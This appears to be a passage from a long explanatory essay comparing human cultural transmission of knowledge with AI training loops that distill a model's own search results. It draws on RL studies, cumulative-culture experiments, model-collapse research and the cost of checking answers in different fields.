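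Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for another source of the gains. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches its length limit scores nothing, so training can raise scores by teaching it to finish. Yang compared 20 trained models with the models they started from and split each gain into finishing, answering correctly once finished (*reliability*), and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts (*reach*). Most of the gain came from finishing where the original model often reached the limit, and from reliability elsewhere. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

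Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them held up. This single-author preprint may be biased against finding large gains in reach, because its main physics set left out problems that one of the starting models never solved. However, Yang also checked the result on 671 physics problems without this filter. Another limitation is that nearly all the trained models were fairly small.

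*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for elementary mathematics. The base model solved all 29 problems that the model had got right only after training, each at least once in 64 attempts. The paper acknowledges that longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the models' internal representations and found that training changed which answers they produced, but not how they represented errors in arithmetic.

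A harder programming task, writing a formal description of what a program should do, gave the opposite result. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained with RL solved 33 problems that its starting model missed in 256 attempts, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model missed. There were about 300 problems, so the share solved rose by roughly 11 percentage points.

Results also differ for tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that act, see the result and act again. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts rose but, strangely, their individual decisions were no better. In the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action 46.8% of the time in a programming task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a game played on a grid.

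The trained model's advantage was in recovering from mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, it made the better choice 67.3% of the time in the programming task, and went on to succeed in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. It needed enough turns to recover, so its lead shrank and sometimes disappeared when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few.

These models trained on whole attempts, including the wrong turns that textbooks leave out, so training on search results may pass on more than a course does in this respect.

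### When reliability becomes a new ability

Zhu and colleagues' result suggests a problem with the question. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so with 256 attempts it has about a 0.26% chance. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve it about 33% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

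Mental abacus is similar, since each bead movement is easy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities in the same way, by making a model better at small tasks until it can combine them into longer ones.

Whether models combine skills seems to depend on the details. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL taught models to combine operations they already knew on strings of letters, and describes this as a new skill. For example, if f reverses a word and g repeats its last letter, f(g(cat)) is "ttac". *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve puzzles with more numbers and with combinations of steps they had not practised, although some combinations remained difficult.

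But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a skill to problems with three to five parts if the model had first seen examples with two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

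In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. RL can strengthen a complete solution only if the model produces one at least occasionally. In experiments with three small models, some models that could reliably perform every step still learned nothing because they never put the steps together. A modest number of worked examples was enough to get learning started. Qu therefore thinks we can't say whether RL creates or amplifies abilities without knowing what the base model can already do.

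A better reward may also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) attributes the apparent limit to rewards that only mark answers right or wrong. When a model received partial credit for getting closer to a target, it could learn from attempts that would otherwise have scored zero. Partial credit is easy to give when the target is a known string of text, but much harder for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

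The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that RL may produce new behaviour mainly near the limit of what a model can do. That could be enough for a search-and-distill loop, because a problem just beyond the limit in one round may be well within it by the next, provided there are suitable problems at every level of difficulty. Courses give people this progression, but a loop that works beyond existing knowledge has no course to follow, so it may stall wherever there is a gap between the problems it can solve and the next useful ones.

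So far, one round of training on search results looks more like study than one might expect. It makes a learner much more reliable at what it has practised but extends its abilities only a little. The AI loop's advantage may be the number of rounds a developer can run, but most of these studies compare a model before and after a single period of training, so they can't show whether small gains in ability add up over many rounds.

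### Why rising scores do not settle the question

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming, but this doesn't prove that gains from distillation accumulate, because developers usually change several things between one system and the next. The new model may be larger, train on better data and spend longer on each problem, as well as training on the results of an earlier model's search. If its score rises from 40% to 70%, we can't tell how many of those 30 points came from distillation.

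The length of the reasoning alone can make a large difference. On one group of problems in Yang's study, the trained models scored 68% and the original models 44% with a limit of 4,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words). With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%. Someone who compared an original model at the short limit with a new model at the long one could easily mistake the gain from extra search for an improvement in the model's thinking.

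A fair test would compare models that had been through different numbers of rounds, while keeping their size, other training data and amount of search the same. Outsiders can't do this with the leading systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems. The smaller models in the RL studies are easier to test, but the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

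### Redesigning the learner

AI researchers change the design of their models all the time, which people have never been able to do with their brains. This difference loosens the human limit more than any of the others. Even if distillation only made existing abilities more reliable, a better design or training method could still make the next model think better. The conclusion that each round gives a system that "thinks no better than the last" would then be false of AI development as a whole.

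Until recently people did nearly all of this work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led, so the figure is only a rough guide. It also doesn't measure how much the work improves the next model.

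Progress has not sped up by as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two reports are compatible, since an AI system can take over a large part of a project without halving the project's total time. If writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% of the original time, which makes it about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

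This is an example of *Amdahl's law*, by which the slowest remaining part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human checking has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Training runs and experiments also take time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, AI could keep making research more efficient while people decide its direction, or AI systems could eventually take over the whole process of improving themselves. Anthropic places itself on the second path. As long as people choose which designs to pursue and check the results, people and AI systems share the power to redesign the learner, and the time people need to understand a new result still limits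 how fast they can go.

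## How errors are kept out of what is passed on

Checking slows a loop down, but a loop without checks passes on its mistakes along with its discoveries. Suppose each person who copies a book has a 99% chance of getting a particular fact right, and nobody who receives a wrong version can correct it. After 50 successive copies, the chance that the fact has survived is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If a proofreader catches nine out of ten errors before the next person starts copying, the chance is about 95%. Even perfect copying would preserve a mistake made by the author.

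Small errors also add up when they go in no particular direction. Derex and colleagues describe a model in which each toolmaker tries to match the size of the previous person's handaxe but can't see differences of less than about 3%. If every error between −3% and +3% is equally likely, the typical error is about 1.7% after one copy and 17% after 100. Some chains of toolmakers drift towards large axes and others towards small ones, so the average size hardly changes. People who resized pictures of handaxes in an experiment produced a similar pattern. This drift doesn't make the axes better unless somebody notices which ones work best and copies those.

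### Planes, towers and sorting methods

In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) studied copying in the laboratory with chains of ten people. Ten chains made paper aeroplanes, and another ten built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each person watched earlier participants for five minutes and then had five minutes to build. They could talk to one another, and the planes and towers stayed on display with their scores written beside them.

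The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres. Heights varied a lot, so the difference between the first and last towers was only just statistically significant, but the upward trend over all ten generations was clear. Designs in separate chains also became more alike, as one would expect if people were keeping whatever worked.

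The scores seem to have helped designs improve. *Conservatism in Laboratory Microsocieties* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010), a later experiment of the same kind, compared immediate with delayed measurement. Scores rose steadily over the generations when measurement was immediate. When it was delayed, there was only very weak evidence of improvement, participants copied more, and each chain's designs became easier to recognise as its own.

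In *Persistence of contrasting traditions in cultural evolution*, Caldwell and Eve (2014) introduced distinctive solutions into chains of people. When people were unsure how successful their work would be, these solutions lasted for several generations. When people were surer, they explored alternatives and the original solutions soon faded. Copying others is sensible if you can't judge a design yourself, but a chain of people who all do this will keep bad designs as well as good ones.

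*Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of selection more directly. Its 3,450 participants had to sort a sequence of numbers without knowing what the numbers were, and passed on their methods over 12 generations in 20 populations. A few people discovered complex methods that worked very well. These methods persisted when participants could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, the methods often died out, and the population settled on worse ones that were easier to pass on. So the bottleneck that makes knowledge easier to learn can also make it worse, unless learners can tell which version is better.

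Even a visible improvement can disappear if people don't adopt it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes chains of people working on a decision problem in which the best route may begin with a loss. People tend to avoid such routes. When the researchers added an algorithm without this tendency, people's performance improved for a while, but later generations lost the gain. People copied the algorithm less often than they copied other people whose solutions were about equally good.

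### A better wheel without a better theory

People can select a better design without knowing why it is better. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that students could slide in or out. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student saw the previous person's last two settings and the speeds they produced, then had five attempts to make the wheel faster.

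Average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, out of a possible 154, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to about 25. The students then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory and pass it on. The wheel's speed depends on two effects. Weights near the axle make it easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can help it start. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of these effects. A student who inherited a theory about one effect usually built wheels to suit it, and came to understand that effect better and the other one worse. The theories made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. Students tested every wheel on the track, but nobody tested the theories directly, so a half-right theory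 could easily be passed on.

*Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by another research team, criticizes the test of understanding. Students could answer "no difference" to each question, but this was never correct. A student who assumed that the three possible answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points, however well they understood the wheel. The team built its own wheel, removed this option and asked more questions, and this time understanding rose along with speed.

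The original experiment also offers some evidence of understanding. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports another researcher's point that students avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. So they were not moving the weights at random, even if they couldn't explain what they were doing. The two experiments leave uncertain how much understanding usually grows as a design improves, but a good result is clearly poor evidence that the explanation handed down with it is right. The same applies when a language model trains on its own correct answers, since some of them will have come from bad reasoning.

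### When faithful teaching helps and when it hinders

Good teaching reduces copying errors, but it also preserves the teacher's own errors and takes time the student could have spent looking for something better. Whether it helps on balance seems to depend on how hard the task is.

In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) asked people to tie knots. Help from an experienced partner was more useful than seeing the finished knot or the intermediate steps, but only with the most complex knots. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) point out that most people have made paper planes before and can copy one from its fold marks. They instead gave people an unfamiliar task, which was to make a basket for carrying rice using 13 materials such as string, skewers and drawing pins. Teaching helped but was not essential.

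Nakata and Takezawa (2023) simulated this trade-off in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*. Learners search a network of linked points for six goals, with larger rewards for goals further away. Each learner has a fixed number of rounds in its lifetime and spends some repeating its teacher's route and the rest exploring. After one round of teaching on the shortest route to a goal five steps away, fewer than 6% of learners reached it on their next attempt.

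| Rounds in a lifetime | Effect of spending more of them on being taught |
|---|---|
| 10 | Rewards rise, but teaching for 30% of the time or less is no better than learning alone |
| 100 | Rewards rise |
| 400 | No clear effect |
| 5,000 | Rewards fall, and with more than 70% teaching they are lower than for learning alone |

Learners with only ten rounds can't find the distant goals by themselves, so anything they fail to inherit is lost. If they have 5,000 rounds, they can find good routes on their own, and long lessons hinder them. Surprisingly, learners rarely improved over the generations if teachers always showed the route they rated most highly. Teachers who sometimes strayed from that route did better, perhaps because the detours gave students more places to start exploring.

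In *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity*, Burdett, Dean and Ronfard (2017) discuss an experiment in which children who had been taught one function of a toy explored it less and discovered fewer of its other functions. They argue that human teachers can limit this problem by showing students when to copy exactly and when to experiment. For example, a chemistry teacher might insist on the correct way to dilute an acid but let students design the rest of the experiment.

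### Science's filters

Scientists try to catch errors before teachers pass them on. An experiment tests a claim against a result the researcher can't choose. A proof lets readers check each step without trusting the author. When other researchers repeat the work, they may find that the first result was due to luck or a fault in one laboratory. In peer review, other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it.

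Peer review is probably the weakest of these, because reviewers usually see only the paper. Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to a paper and sent it to a medical journal's reviewers, who found fewer than three on average (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008).

Replication is a better test but takes much more work. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. Some of the findings that failed to replicate may still be true, since a replication can miss a real effect.

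These filters can also fail together, as they did over the number of human chromosomes. In 1923 Theophilus Painter reported that human cells contain 48. Others counted them and agreed, and textbooks gave the number as 48 for about three decades. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, using better methods for spreading the chromosomes apart, reported that there were 46. Their paper mentions three colleagues who had repeatedly counted 46 in human cells but abandoned their study because they couldn't find all 48.

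Many people had checked Painter's count, but they knew what answer to expect. Replication filters out errors only to the extent that the people doing it are prepared to get a different answer. If three laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.1%. If the second and third adjust their counts to match the first, the chance that all three make it is still about 10%.

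### What happens when models train on their own output

AI developers face the same problem when a model trains on text or images that an earlier model produced. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that repeated training of this kind can make a model lose variety and drift away from the real data, which they call *model collapse*. We can see why with a model that only has to learn a bell curve:

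1. Start with real data that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and draw 100 numbers from them. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)
2. Calculate the mean and variance of those 100 numbers. The bell curve with these values is the first model.
3. Draw 100 new numbers from the model and throw away the old ones.
4. Fit the next model to the new numbers, and repeat.

The numbers in a sample always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the variance shrinks by an average of 1% each round. It averages about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The mean also drifts, because each model takes its mean from the last sample, whose average is slightly off by chance. Eventually, the model produces almost the same number every time, and that number is typically about one original standard deviation from the true average.

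Unusual cases tend to disappear first. If one document in 100 uses a rare method, a random sample of 100 documents has a 37% chance of not including it. A model that only counts what is in its data will then never produce the method, so no later model can learn it.

Shumailov and colleagues found the same kind of decline in a small language model. When they gave the ninth generation a passage about medieval church architecture, it continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

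Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their old data. Suppose a model knows the variance and only has to learn the average. If each new batch of data replaces the last, each round adds a fresh random error, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If developers keep every batch, the second batch is only half of the total, the third only a third, and so on. The error in the i-th batch then moves the average by only 1/i as much, and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total after many rounds is

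1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the squared error of the first round. This is the sum from the Basel problem, so the squared error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data. In experiments with models of text, images and molecules, keeping the old data also prevented collapse.

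In the example, keeping the original data holds the squared error below 1.64 times its starting value but never reduces it below that starting value, because the new batches contain no information about the real average that wasn't already in the first one. Keeping the original data can therefore protect what a search-and-distill loop has learned without adding new information.

By 2025 much of the remaining disagreement was about what "collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) found eight different definitions in the literature. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) uses a strict one, under which a model has collapsed if more data no longer improve it, and shows that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can cause this. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who showed that errors need not grow without limit.

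Neither result shows what happens when developers select the best output before training on it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues described earlier, a program checked every answer. Further training could still make a model's answers less varied, so filtering out wrong answers isn't enough by itself to keep rare correct ones.

### What an external check changes

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a program that checks them accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones. The next model can then learn from data that are about 93% correct, compared with 60% for the first model's unchecked answers. The check adds information about which answers are right, which the bell-curve example lacked.

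An imperfect check can be enough to prevent model collapse, as Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse*, but it has to tell right from wrong reasonably well. If it accepted 80% of the wrong answers, only 64% of the training data would be correct, hardly better than with no check. Selection can also apply to whole learners, as when Cook and colleagues chose the best agent of a generation for newcomers to learn from.

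A model that checks its own work is in a similar position to the researchers who expected 48 chromosomes. If it has learned something false, it will probably accept answers that depend on that error, and asking it to check again won't help much. A second model may make the same mistake if it trained on similar data. Running the code or doing the experiment is more likely to reveal the error.

Even a perfect check can only choose among the answers that the search produces. Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, gives the example of chimpanzees that make spears by biting branches. If they kept only the sharpest spears, they would get better at biting, but biting crushes the fibres and makes them damp, so the spears could never be very sharp. Sharper spears would require a different method, such as cutting the wood with a stone flake. Paper planes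 have a similar limit, because there is only so much one can do with a single sheet. A loop that selects well will therefore eventually stop improving unless its search can find new methods or materials.

### How much it costs to check an answer

Some answers are much easier to check than others.

| Field | Usual test | Time for one test | What the test may leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check each step of a proof | Often seconds or minutes by computer once the proof is in a formal language, but months or years for some human readers | Whether the theorem is worth knowing |
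| Laboratory science | Run an experiment and repeat it | Days to years | Whether the result holds outside the laboratory |
| Long-run policy | Compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise | Often decades | Whether something else caused the difference |

The last kind of test can be slow. Norway's school reform, described earlier, took place in the 1960s, but Brinch and Galloway's study of its effect on test scores did not appear until 2012.

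If each round has to wait for the result of the last, a one-hour test allows up to 8,760 rounds a year. A six-month experiment allows two, and a policy that takes 20 years to show its effects allows five in a century. Running a thousand experiments at once tests more ideas in each round, but it doesn't let anyone use the results sooner.

Researchers can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. This is risky because a treatment may improve the sign without improving the outcome. Doctors once gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting fewer of them to die. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial reported in full in 1991, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A loop that selected drugs by their effect on heartbeats would have kept these two drugs despite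 the deaths.

AI loops seem likely to have their largest advantage over human ones in mathematics, because people take a long time to read a difficult proof, whereas a computer can check a formal one quickly. A shortage of qualified readers should slow human mathematics, but an AI loop is more likely to slow down when it runs out of problems at the right level of difficulty, or when people can't keep up with deciding which of its theorems matter.

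In laboratory science, both kinds of loop have to wait for experiments. If experiments take 80% of a project's time and AI reduces the time for everything else to zero, the project is only 1.25 times as fast. An AI system could help more by choosing better experiments, so that a project needs fewer, or by running them in an automated laboratory. But cells still take time to grow, and researchers still have to follow patients in a five-year trial for five years.

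The advantage should be smallest in long-run policy, where an AI system could quickly propose thousands of policies but would have no better way than people do of finding out which ones work. We infer this ranking of the three fields from how long the tests take, and we don't have a direct comparison of human and AI loops across them. The nearest experimental evidence is on a much smaller scale. When Caldwell and Millen delayed the measurements, people copied one another more and hardly improved. Policymakers who can't tell which policies work may also copy what others have done, and an AI system that learns from their records would learn to do the same.
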